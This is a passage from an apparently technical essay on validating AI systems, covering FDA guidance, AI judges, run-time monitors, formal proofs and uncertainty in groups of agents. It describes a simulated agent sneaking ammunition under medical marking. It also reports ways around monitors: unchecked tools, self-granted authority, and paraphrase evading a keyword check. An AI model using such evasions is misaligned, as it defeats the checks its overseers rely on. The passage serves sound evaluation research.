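For step 4, the sponsor describes the model's architecture and inputs, the origin of the training data, and the techniques used to prevent overfitting. The sponsor then tests the finished model on data not used in its development, perhaps from a different clinical trial, and reports measures such as sensitivity (the share of true cases the model finds) with confidence intervals. This closely corresponds to validation on a new specimen. The only verification requested is quality control of the computer code. The draft contains nothing like the convergence test from the edge crack, because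 the sponsor has no mesh to refine and no exact solution to approach.

The FDA also has no counterpart to Sandia's physics element. A neural network is fitted entirely to data, so it would score 0 on that element however well it predicted. The FDA instead says the data should be relevant, which includes being representative of the patients or the manufacturing process, and reliable, which means accurate, complete and traceable. It rates risk as low, medium or high but doesn't assign levels to any of this evidence.

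This changes the argument that connects a test to a use. A test on a bar applies to a plate because the same equations govern both. Results from one group of trial participants apply to the next only if the two groups are alike, and no equation can make up for differences between them. The FDA recognises this problem and wants sponsors to monitor the performance of models that stay in use. In one respect, though, the draft comes closer to what Szabó wants than the standards he criticises do. If a sponsor shows that a model identifies 95 per cent of the participants who go on to have the reaction, and gives a confidence interval, it has an error figure for the quantity on which the decision depends.

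The guidance still appears to be a draft. The FDA drug centre's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* describes it as one, and Drug Discovery News listed it in 2026 as awaiting finalisation. The vendor IntuitionLabs also called it a draft in a page updated on 16 October 2026. In July the drug centre added AI guidance to the list of documents it planned to issue during the year, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, but this may be a different document.

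Staff departures could slow the FDA's work on AI. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency has lost its commissioner, its chief AI officer and its acting chief information officer. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact for questions, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who was leading the agency-wide work on AI. Sponsors still have reason to read the draft, since the agency's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023.

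ASME's subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70, does not appear to have published a standard. The ASME standards that Szabó lists cover terminology, solid mechanics, fluid dynamics and heat transfer, and medical devices. Joshua Kaizer, of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has proposed a credibility framework for learned models, but it does not have the standing of a consensus standard such as V&V 40.

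### When the model acts

The model for Drug A already comes close to acting, since its output alone determines which participants go home, but it answers one question in the same form for every participant. The military planning assistant from the first section, by contrast, has a coordinator that assigns work as a plan develops, and each helper's answer can raise new questions for the others. Whether supplies can reach a certain port by Friday might matter in one run and never come up again. No one could list all the questions of interest in advance, and each agent's role depends partly on what the coordinator decides during the run.

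A context of use for such a group would have to describe what the agents may do. For instance, it could specify that they may read the supply databases and draft movement orders but not send them, and that they must stop when the campaign ends. An assessor can check these limits because ordinary software can enforce them. However, the limits do not describe how the agents will behave within them, whereas the context of use for the Drug A model does describe how that model will behave.

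The FDA has a related problem with medical devices that use generative AI, which can answer questions nobody listed in advance. It published a discussion paper in August 2026 (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*) and is considering a "competency-based approach" (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The name suggests an assessment of general abilities, somewhat like a doctor's licensing exam, though the agency is still collecting comments on the idea.

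Model influence is easier to define for agents, but it can change without anyone noticing. On paper, the planning assistant has limited influence because it only offers options and staff officers decide. In practice, its influence depends on how often the officers catch a bad option, which a test team could measure by planting some. If the officers caught 18 of 20 planted options in the first month and 9 of 20 in the sixth, the share getting through would have risen from 10 to 55 per cent. The assistant's influence would have grown even if its software and paperwork had stayed the same. The FDA recommends evaluating the human and the AI together where a human is involved, but for an assistant in daily use, one such evaluation before deployment would not be enough.

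If the agents can send orders themselves, there is no other evidence to weigh, and influence is as high as it can be. A developer might add reviewing agents to lower it. Two reviewers that each miss one bad order in ten will together miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes are independent. If both run on the same model and miss the same bad orders, they will still miss one in ten. The volume measurement for Drug B avoids this particular problem, because a physical measurement is unlikely to miss the same errors as an image-reading model.

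Decision consequence changes the most. The FDA wants it rated separately from model influence and without regard to how the sponsor uses the model. That works for Drug A because the danger of sending the wrong person home is the same whoever makes the decision. For a group of agents, the possible harm depends on their tools, and giving them a tool that sends orders raises both influence and consequence. Harm can also build up over a run. A rater who looked at orders one at a time would call each order that moves one truck low-risk, but five hundred of them could empty a depot. The rating should therefore cover the worst outcome the agents' permissions allow over a whole run.

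The controls in step 7 carry over to agents fairly easily. For example, ordinary code outside the agents can block any run from moving more than ten trucks, which limits the harm from bad movement orders whatever the agents decide.

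## Verification: checking the computation when there are no governing equations

A limit of ten trucks per run is easy to verify, because a tester can have the agents try to move an eleventh. The plan for using the ten trucks is much harder to verify, because no equation gives the right plan and often there is no written specification for it to meet. By contrast, most verification of physics codes depends on the equation they start from.

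### From exact solutions to learned models

The edge crack came with a formula, but most problems don't. Engineers get round this by working backwards, which they call the method of manufactured solutions. Suppose a program solves u″(x) = f(x). The engineer picks a solution, say u = sin x, and differentiates it twice to find the f that would produce it, which is −sin x. Given that f and the right boundary values, the program should return sin x. If E(h) is the error with elements of size h, the observed order of convergence is

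p = log₂[E(h) / E(h/2)]

For the crack, the error fell from 0.80 to 0.40, so p was 1. Each numerical method has a theoretical value of p, and a program that falls short of it has a bug or too coarse a mesh.

*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of this still works when a neural network learns to imitate a physical simulation. One example is a network that predicts how fast a Greenland glacier moves from the ice's thickness and the friction beneath it. For most neural networks, nobody has proved how fast the error should shrink. There is also no general way to refine a network, comparable to halving the elements in a mesh, and the error often stops falling because training settles on weights that are good but not the best. Convergence tests do work for some learned models with better-developed theory,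 such as Gaussian processes.

For the rest, Jakeman and colleagues recommend substitutes. One, which is close to a manufactured solution, is to generate artificial data from a model with random, known weights and check whether training on that data recovers the known answers. Another is to retrain the model on different samples of data and from different random starting points, and report how much the error varies. They consider it insufficient to test a trained model once on held-out data, as is usual, because this doesn't show how the error would change with more data or a larger model.

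The glacier network approximates a simulation, so an engineer can check it by running that simulation under new conditions and comparing the results. A language-model agent with an open-ended task doesn't approximate an existing simulation, so an engineer can't check it this way.

| Part of verification | Physical code | Learned model of a physical system | Agent with an open-ended task |
|---|---|---|---|
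| Known answer | Exact or manufactured solution | Artificial data, or the original simulation | None |
| Refinement | Smaller elements, at a known rate | More data or a larger network, with a known rate for only some models | None |
| Error estimate without a known answer | Extrapolation from several meshes | Variation across training samples and random starts | Variation across repeated runs |
| Ordinary software tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the code around the model |

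Estimating an agent's error from the spread between repeated runs is less reliable than it seems, because an agent that misreads its orders in the same way every time will produce runs that agree closely and are all wrong.

### The oracle problem

Without an exact solution, testers need another independent standard of correct behaviour. Software engineers call this an *oracle*, and the difficulty of finding one is the oracle problem. Some tasks come with a fairly good oracle. Testers can check an agent's bug fix by running the project's own tests on the patch, and check a booking change by comparing the final database with the correct one.

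Both of these checks look only at the end state. Richard and colleagues list failures that such grading misses, including steps in the wrong order and irreversible side effects. The oracle therefore has to check the trajectory as well as the final answer. This is sometimes straightforward, as when a tester writes a rule that the agent must confirm a customer's identity before changing a booking. The tester can apply that rule to the log of every run, even when the wording differs between runs.

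The right standard isn't always clear, though. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared two customer-service agents whose success rates differed by nine points when measured by the final database. An AI model that graded the same runs ranked the agents in the opposite order because it penalised a procedural habit that the database check ignored. Which grade is right depends on whether the habit matters to the business, which testing can't determine.

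### AI judges as the standard

The grader in that comparison was an *AI judge*, a language model that classifies an agent's run as a success or failure based on the record of that run. AI judges are popular because human grading is slow and expensive, and a long run can have hundreds of steps.

Automated judges do well on narrow questions. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, a judge with explicit criteria agreed with human annotators on 95.7 per cent of them, over 100 trajectories. In *iOSWorld* (2026), another phone benchmark, the judge made no errors about taps and swipes but was wrong on 13 to 16 per cent of criteria about meaning, such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports a similar pattern for coding agents. Judges agreed strongly with people about whether an agent had read certain files, but struggled to determine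 whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking its actions through a long log.

Judges can be consistent and still make these errors. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites large evaluations in which judges' repeated verdicts agreed with each other at above 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but were systematically biased. Judges can also be manipulated. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but none of its actions, raised false positives by up to 90 per cent.

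An engineer would normally deal with a biased instrument by measuring its bias and correcting for it. Li's results suggest that this often fails for judges, because the bias depends on which agent the judge is grading. Suppose an old and a new version of an agent each solve 50 of 100 tasks. The judge accepts 45 of the 50 good solutions from each version, but it accepts 5 of the old version's bad solutions and 10 of the new version's, which are more convincing. It reports 50 successes for the old version and 55 for the new, an improvement that doesn't exist. Correcting the new score with the error rates measured on the old version makes matters worse:

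(0.55 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.5625

The false improvement has grown from 5 points to 6.25.

Li tested this on 20 pairs of coding-agent versions and 250 tasks, using the projects' own tests as the reference. Three judges were each tested on every pair, and in 32 of the 60 comparisons the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. The judges accepted failed patches more often when the agent was more capable. Reusing the old version's error rates raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points, though some of that increase is sampling noise, which the correction also magnifies. The reference tests are also imperfect, and the patches have not yet had an independent human review.

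*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion mathematically: if a judge's errors depend on the trajectories it reads, its error rates can't in general carry over from one agent to another. Both papers propose that people check a sample of the current agent's runs, but the judge then saves little work. With 80 labelled tasks, adding its verdicts narrowed Li's uncertainty interval by only 5 per cent. An adaptive agent may also need a new sample after every substantial change in its memory. Richard and colleagues conclude that judges are better suited to exploration and triage than to certification, which seems right on this evidence.

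### Rules checked at run time

Testers can run convergence tests on any physics in the simulator. In the conventional code around the agents, they can check that each tool accepts only the right kind of data and that the log records what happened. Errors in the log are easy to miss. For example, if one tool call makes several facts true at once but the log records them at successive times, every deadline that a rule measures will shift without an error message.

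Testers can also verify a *run-time monitor*, a program that checks each action against written rules before the action takes effect. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, October 2026) describes one built for a simulated agent that organises medical evacuations. One of its rules is that an aircraft under the protective medical marking must carry nothing outside its medical function. In one scenario the agent requests the marking, plans a route across the front line, adds a mention of ammunition to the cargo list's free text, and sends the aircraft over the line. Each step is allowed on its own, so a filter that checks calls one at a time would let them all through.

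The system therefore combines three monitors, for place, time and the content of text. It applies each proposed call to a copy of the simulated world, checks the rules there, and carries out the call only if it passes. Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine attacks and nine harmless runs:

| Monitors in use | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Any one of the three | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
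| The best pair | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, blocking definite violations | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, also blocking suspected violations | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| A filter on single calls | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Nine attacks are too few to establish a rate, so the evaluation also included 400 randomly generated variations, and the full system made no mistakes on them. In a further experiment, a small language model did the planning and received malicious instructions. It reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without the monitors and in none of 12 with them, although with so few runs the true rate with monitors could still be as high as 24 per cent.

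The largest experiment used a simple scripted planner that didn't know the rules. It broke the rules in 77 per cent of 400 missions without the monitors and in none with them. But with the monitors, it delivered the casualty's record in 85 per cent of missions, down from 100 per cent. In all 60 failed missions, no permitted facility was within reach.

Part of this work is verification in the strict sense. The time rules are logical formulas, so Kekatos and colleagues could also run them through MonPoly, an established, independent monitoring program. MonPoly and their own monitor reported violations at the same six of 32 moments. The text monitor gives weaker assurance because it only searches for listed words, which an attacker could avoid by paraphrasing. Another limitation is that the people who wrote the rules also created the attacks.

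They also found ways around the monitors. Three tools could place a casualty's record on a forbidden server without triggering the location check, and the agent could grant itself the authority that a rule required. Both faults lay outside the rules, which were correct as written. The team fixed the faults and added a test that tries to put a record on a forbidden server using every tool that can place one.

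Planting violations like this is necessary because good results don't show that a check is working. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, bypassed the run-time check in a simulated investment agent and saw no change in its results. That agent didn't contain a language model, but the same thing could easily happen in an agent that does.

Monitors work best when each tool has a known effect. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows why safety cannot be verified in general when an agent can run any program. An agent might run a harmless program p and, if p ever finishes, run a dangerous program q. Predicting whether the agent will reach q means predicting whether p will finish, and no algorithm can do that for every program. Real computers have limited memory and time, which makes the question answerable in principle but still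 intractable in general. Verifying a particular agent with a dozen simple tools may still be possible. A cautious designer can also refuse all programs outside an approved list, but this excludes many harmless ones.

### Proof, and where specifications come from

A formal proof can cover every case instead of a sample, and AI has recently made such proofs much easier to produce. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how the model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the programs will not crash on any input under 64 megabytes, within a modelled processor and operating system. The proofs run to about 180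 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

Nobody has to read those lines or trust Claude, because a small, separately verified program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid, as Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*. People do have to trust the statement that the proof establishes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and models. They work for a firm that sells verification, but the libraries support their argument. The specifications came from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs and watch for crashes. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib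 compression format matches the published standard, RFC 1950. In both cases, people had already decided what the software should do.

The same methods could prove that the code enforcing the ten-truck limit never allows an eleventh truck. To prove that a group of agents behaves acceptably, someone would first have to define "acceptably" as a condition on trajectories that a program can check. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that proposes two changes to a military plan. The first moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the second removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before it begins. Both are valid reassignments of a unit, and a rule against the second is easy to write once somebody has thought of it. It is harder to write a rule for an agent that changes its priorities, because the agent may be responding correctly to new intelligence or misreading the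 commander's intent, and the output can look the same. A specification that distinguished the two would have to include the commander's intent, which is rarely written down in enough detail.

An AI model could draft the missing specification, but a proof checker can't check whether the draft matches what people want, and people may not agree on what they want. Franco and Gershenson point out that a program that harms Bob and spares Alice may seem safe to Alice, so their theorems assume that someone has already defined which programs are dangerous.

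A long list of prohibitions wouldn't be enough, because agents that do nothing satisfy all of them. The monitors of Kekatos and colleagues can't express the requirement that a casualty must eventually reach a surgical facility. In the 60 failed missions, the planner obeyed every rule but the record never arrived, and a medical commander might well have preferred to break a rule.

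## Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty in groups of learning agents

Whoever approves a system like the evacuation planner needs an estimate of how often it will fail in use and a sense of how far off that estimate may be. To judge that error, an assessor has to ask how much of the uncertainty comes from chance and how much from ignorance.

### Chance, ignorance and the choice of model

Engineers usually treat the variation in the cracked plate's toughness as chance, or *aleatory* uncertainty. The crack has one definite length, so not knowing that length is ignorance, or *epistemic* uncertainty.

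The line between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty is less firm than it sounds. Each plate has a definite toughness, and an engineer could learn something about it by cutting a sample from the plate's edge and breaking it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. By that definition, the plate's toughness is aleatory for most engineers but epistemic for one who can test a sample. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about a coin toss, which stops being pure chance for anyone who knows the coin's exact physical state.

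The share of uncertainty that engineers report as epistemic depends partly on the model they choose. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a National Academies review of a method for estimating seismic hazard, compares two models of the same region. In one, earthquakes occur at random at a steady rate. The other represents individual faults, whose positions and stresses are not well known. Both give about the same average hazard, but the fault model contains far more epistemic uncertainty because it includes many more facts that someone could find out.

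Engineers distinguish between aleatory uncertainty (chance) and epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge) mainly because the remedies differ. They can allow for chance by adding margin, such as a thicker plate, but when the problem is lack of knowledge, it may be cheaper to measure the unknown quantity.

### A band instead of a single number

Suppose an inspector can say only that the crack is between 3 and 7 millimetres long. The stress is still 200 MPa, and the toughness still has a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 4. The engineer now runs two loops, one inside the other, a method called *nested sampling*. The outer loop picks a crack length. The inner loop holds that length fixed, draws perhaps 10,000 values of toughness, and counts how many plates break. Then the outer loop picks another length. With enough draws, the formula from the fracture example gives these results:

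| Crack length | Stress intensity K (MPa√m) | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 21.7 | 0.05% |
| 4 mm | 25.1 | 0.7% |
| 5 mm | 28.1 | 4.2% |
| 6 mm | 30.8 | 14% |
| 7 mm | 33.2 | 33% |

Each pass through the outer loop also yields a whole distribution of breaking stresses. Write F(x | a) for the fraction of plates that have broken by stress x if the crack has length a. The curve for 3 millimetres centres on 322 MPa and the curve for 7 millimetres on 211 MPa. The engineer keeps the lowest and highest values at every stress:

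F_low(x) = min F(x | a) and F_high(x) = max F(x | a), over all a from 3 to 7 mm

The band between these two curves is a *probability box*, or p-box. At the working stress of 200 MPa, it runs from about 0.05 to 33 per cent. The slope of each curve comes from chance, and the gap between the curves comes from ignorance, which measurement can reduce. If a better instrument put the crack between 4 and 5 millimetres, the band would shrink to between 0.7 and 4.2 per cent. Other unknowns would widen the original band. If the mean toughness could also be off by 1.3 in either direction, as it might be after only ten tests, the band would run from about 0.01 to 45 per cent.

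Averaging the chance of failure over the possible crack lengths can give an acceptable figure even when the chance is too high for some of those lengths. If every length from 3 to 7 millimetres is equally likely, the average chance of failure is about 8.5 per cent, which would satisfy a rule that allows 10. But the chance exceeds 10 per cent for any crack longer than about 5.7 millimetres, and on the same assumption there is a one-in-three chance that the crack is that long. The average also depends on which lengths the engineer assumes are more likely. If she assumes that 5 millimetres is the most likely length and that the probability falls evenly to zero at 3 and 7, the average drops to 6.4 per cent, even though she has no new information about the crack.

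Averaging also hides dependence between failures, which Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen consider the more important reason to get the classification right. Suppose two plates sit side by side so that one can back up the other. Each carries 200 MPa, and both have cracks of the same unknown length. Multiplying 8.5 per cent by itself gives about a 0.7 per cent chance that both break. If all lengths are equally likely, the correct figure is about 1.6 per cent, because a crack long enough to endanger one plate endangers the other too.

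Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, show how wide such a band can get in a simple problem. A structure has an average strength of 50 and carries an average load of 20, with standard deviations of 10 and 4. If those four numbers are exact, the chance of failure is 0.27 per cent. Li and colleagues then let each mean vary by up to 10 per cent either way, the standard deviation of the strength by 10 per cent and that of the load by 25 per cent. The chance of failure is then between about 0.005 and 2.8 per cent, a range they consider too wide to be meaningful. A p-box also doesn't show where in the range the true value is likely to be, and it has no built-in way to incorporate new data. For that, they recommend putting a probability distribution on the unknown numbers and updating it with Bayes' theorem, if there is enough knowledge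 to justify the distribution.

The nested loops are easy to misuse. The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* gives the example of a pipe that leaks once a crack forms and grows through the wall. The time to a leak is T + W/R, where T is the time until the crack forms, W is the wall thickness and R is the growth rate. T and R both vary at random. Putting T in the outer loop gives a very different band from putting R there, although the average is the same. Neither band measures ignorance, because the analyst knows both distributions and the chance of a leak is a fixed number. The same could happen with the plate. If "3 to 7 millimetres" described the spread of cracks across a large fleet, 8.5 per cent would be the share of the fleet that breaks.

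### What is uncertain about a group of agents

The military planning assistant, with its coordinator and three helpers, contains at least five kinds of uncertainty.

| Source | Example | Class | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of outputs | The coordinator drafts different plans from the same report | Aleatory | Turning the sampling off |
| Unknown inputs | Next month's reports and objectives | Both | Records of real use, which reveal the usual mix but not the next report |
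| Unknown partners | Which version of the supply helper the supplier will install | Epistemic, as a rule | Asking the supplier, or testing each version |
| Unknown learned dispositions | What the coordinator does when two reports conflict | Epistemic | More tests, or inspection of the model |
| Choices of others who respond | An enemy who watches where the convoys go | Disputed | Intelligence, for a while |

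Random sampling makes a language model's output vary, and this variation counts as chance because the people running the system choose not to control it. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and ordinary software then picks one with a random-number generator. The generator is a predictable program, so a tester who records its starting value can often reproduce a run.

Uncertainty about learned dispositions is epistemic if nobody changes the weights or the memory. The coordinator already has a settled way of handling conflicting reports, for example, but testers don't know what it is. In an adaptive group, that can change while they are finding out. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026) classifies such changes separately, as architectural morphing. A system that reorganises itself during use follows its own rules of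 adaptation, so its behaviour is not random, but nobody can work out at design time which form it will take.

### Testing with one partner and deploying with another

Suppose the coordinator and its supply helper fail together in 1 per cent of runs when the helper is version A, and in 20 per cent when it is version B. The test team, which has only version A, carries out a thousand runs and sees ten joint failures, giving a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. The interval is correctly calculated, but the runs provide no information about how often the two fail together when the helper is version B.

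The interval accounts only for sampling error in those thousand runs. With 100,000 runs and 1,000 failures, it would narrow to between 0.94 and 1.06 per cent, but the estimate would still be too low by a factor of 20 for the helper the team was about to receive. Alzahrani found a similar problem in the simulated investment agent, which plans by drawing possible market outcomes from a learned model. Raising the number of draws from 512 to 4,096 recovered none of the lost performance, because more draws reduce sampling error but don't correct the model's faults. Alzahrani also proposes recording each claim as supported, unsupported, unresolved or not evaluated. The failure rate with version B should be recorded as "not evaluated", however many runs the team has done with version A.

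Now suppose the assessor has learned both failure rates and thinks the two versions equally likely, so the average failure rate is 10.5 per cent. If every run draws its helper at random, a thousand runs will bring about 105 failures, give or take 20. If the supplier installs a single version everywhere, a thousand runs will bring about 10 failures or about 200, and practically never 105. The uncertainty about the helper's version comes from chance in the first case and from the assessor's ignorance in the second. Nothing in the software distinguishes the two cases, so the assessor has to find out how the supplier will install it.

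For a single unknown version, the band runs from 1 to 20 per cent, just as the plate's ran from 0.05 to 33 per cent. But the inspector could put limits on the crack's length, and the formula gave the chance of failure at lengths nobody had tested. There is no scale that places version C between A and B, and no equation for calculating its failure rate from its description. If the assessor knows only that some later version will replace A, the band has to run from 0 to 100 per cent. Testing with many versions helps if future ones will resemble them, but that is an assumption about the supplier. The operator can also refuse updates, which makes the version a known condition of use.

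### When the other side responds

The supply helper's version doesn't depend on the coordinator's plans, but an enemy's choices do. Suppose the coordinator sends each day's convoy along a north road or a south road, and the enemy can ambush one road a day. Records show that the enemy has chosen the north road on 80 per cent of days. If the test team treats this as chance, the best plan is to send every convoy south, and the simulation predicts an ambush on 20 per cent of days. Once the enemy notices, it switches to the south road and ambushes every convoy. The 80 per cent was a real frequency under the old convoy plan, but it stopped holding because the coordinator acted on it.

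Ordinary ignorance isn't a good description either, because acting on what we learn about the enemy can change the enemy's behavior, whereas measuring a crack doesn't make it longer. Suppose intelligence officers discover that the enemy ambushes whichever road carried more convoys the week before. The assistant can then switch roads every week and avoid every ambush, until the enemy stops finding convoys and changes its rule.

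Researchers disagree about how to classify this kind of uncertainty. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) treats the goals, motivations and capabilities of potential attackers as epistemic, because intelligence work can improve what decision makers know about them. Zhang and colleagues treat "interaction uncertainty" as separate from both chance and lack of knowledge. They call it strategically irreducible because the outcome results from the parties adapting to one another. Their own example is a group of agents that helps cardiologists interpret heart scans. Their argument is conceptual, with illustrations, and they don't measure how much uncertainty remains once the parties know each other well.

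The two positions are compatible if they concern different questions. The enemy's aims and capabilities are facts that investigation can uncover. Uncertainty about the enemy's next action fits neither the epistemic nor the aleatory class well, because the probability of each action depends on the plan that planners will choose using the estimate. Under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, this uncertainty would be epistemic whenever the modeller sees a way to reduce it, but that assumes the reduction will last once someone uses the improved estimate.

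Many simulations treat such opponents as random. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes judging an AI system over many simulated runs, each in a randomly drawn "world" that may include counterparties and adversaries. These adversaries could react within a run, but they come from the same distribution whichever policy is being tested, so the average doesn't account for an adversary who studies the chosen policy and prepares for it.

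A safer method puts the enemy in the outer loop and searches for its most damaging response instead of drawing one at random. In the convoy example, an assistant that picks the road by tossing a coin each morning meets an ambush half the time whatever the enemy does, provided the enemy can't foresee the toss. That rate is worse than the simulation predicted, but the enemy can't raise it. This guarantee holds only if someone has listed all the enemy's options, and an enemy able to ambush both roads would void it. The method also suits adversaries better than colleagues. Staff officers respond to the assistant too, perhaps by checking its options less carefully after a good month, and a test that assumed they would always do the most damaging thing would reject every system.

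### Stated confidence and actual success

Language models can estimate their own chance of success, so the agents themselves might supply some of the missing estimates. Researchers usually test such estimates for *calibration*. An agent is calibrated if it succeeds on 80 per cent of the tasks for which it states 80 per cent confidence, and likewise at every other level. Researchers measure miscalibration by the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, which is ideally 0. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. An agent that succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks and always states 70 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which tasks it will fail.

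Without special training, agents tend to greatly overestimate their chance of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that one model, Gemini, predicted success on 77 per cent of tasks it had just finished but had succeeded on only 22 per cent. Asking the model to look for bugs in the work tended to give the best calibration, though it remained overconfident. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks stated 77 per cent confidence on average but succeeded only 31 per cent of the time. The calibration error was 0.46 halfway through and still 0.34 at the end, when stopping the agent would have saved little.

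*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found uncertainty scores useful for ranking, but not as probabilities until they are corrected against real outcomes. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that even the ranking was weak. Their agent answered 300 questions by searching for documents and restated its confidence at each step. Steps from successful runs had higher confidence than steps from failed runs only about 59 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The agent's calibration error was 0.125, against 0.046 for a baseline that used only the number of steps so far. The comparison slightly favours the baseline, which the researchers had fitted to real outcomes. When they corrected the agent's confidence in a similar way, its error fell to 0.028. The model dates from 2024, and Lin and colleagues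 caution against drawing conclusions about current frontier agents from it.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that rewarding an agent during training for confidence that matched the outcome of its task cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it had more difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This looks much like the distinction between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. An agent can learn how difficult a task is, while much of the variation between attempts may be due to chance in sampling, although the agent could predict a little of that variation in one of the test environments.

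Calibrated confidence at each step does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole run. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task in which both steps must succeed. Suppose both steps succeed if a hidden coin lands heads and fail otherwise. An agent that states 50 per cent confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 25 per cent, but the run succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the agent is still perfectly calibrated at each step, but the run never succeeds. Errors shared between agents cause the same problem in a group.

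Calibration measured in one set of conditions also may not hold in others. An agent that learned to state 99 per cent confidence while working with version A could still state 99 per cent with version B but be right only 80 per cent of the time.

### Whether to keep the distinction

*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) makes the fullest case for moving beyond the split between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. It starts with the conflict between definitions. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two, that an event is certain or that it is impossible. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining possibilities disagree would say it is at its maximum, while those who measure it by how many possibilities remain would say it is close to zero.

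The distinction also causes problems in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of epistemic and aleatory uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the two estimates carried almost the same information. Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on whether an agent can ask questions. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, the uncertainty is irreducible for a program that must answer at once, but easy to reduce for one that can ask which country the user means. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) likewise calls the division "too crude" for tracing where a language model's uncertainty comes from.

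A standard formula, which Lin and colleagues set out, shows another weakness. It splits the total uncertainty about an answer y into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + I(y; θ)

H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is, and θ stands for the possible versions of the model that fit the training data. The first term on the right represents chance. The last term, I, represents ignorance, measured by how much the versions' predictions differ. Suppose one version gives a road a 90 per cent chance of being open and another gives it 10 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each version's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits count as ignorance. But a deployed agent usually runs on a single model. If that model gives the road a 50 per cent chance, there is no other version to compare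 it with, and the formula assigns the whole bit to chance, even if a phone call could establish whether the road is open.

The best argument for keeping the distinction is that an agent needs it to decide what to do. As Lin and colleagues point out, an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, while a missing fact calls for a search or a handover to a person. An agent can't tell from a single confidence score which is needed. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves accept that the terms remain useful, as long as people define them and say what the estimate is for.

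These criticisms mostly concern attempts to extract two numbers from a model's output. They apply much less to the nested loops, because there the assessor decides what to hold fixed and what to vary, and can see which version of a partner is installed. Whether something is due to chance or ignorance matters less in these loops than whether it will stay the same throughout the deployment, vary from run to run, or react to what the agents do. An assessment of a group of agents needs a category for things that react, which the split between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty doesn't provide.

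The seismic review objects, more radically, that a decision maker may not need the separation at all. A sensible person bets the same way on a coin before the toss and after it has landed out of sight, although the uncertainty has changed from chance to ignorance. So if nobody expects to learn much during the life of a project, the average risk is enough. The review makes an exception for cases where the estimate may change later and a rise would force expensive changes. Groups of agents often fall under that exception. Suppose an authority allows failure rates of up to 12 per cent and approves the coordinator because of the 10.5 per cent average. If the supplier then installs version B everywhere, a few hundred runs will show that the real rate is about 20 per cent, and the authority will have to withdraw a system that people already rely on.

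## Validation domains: when test results hold in use

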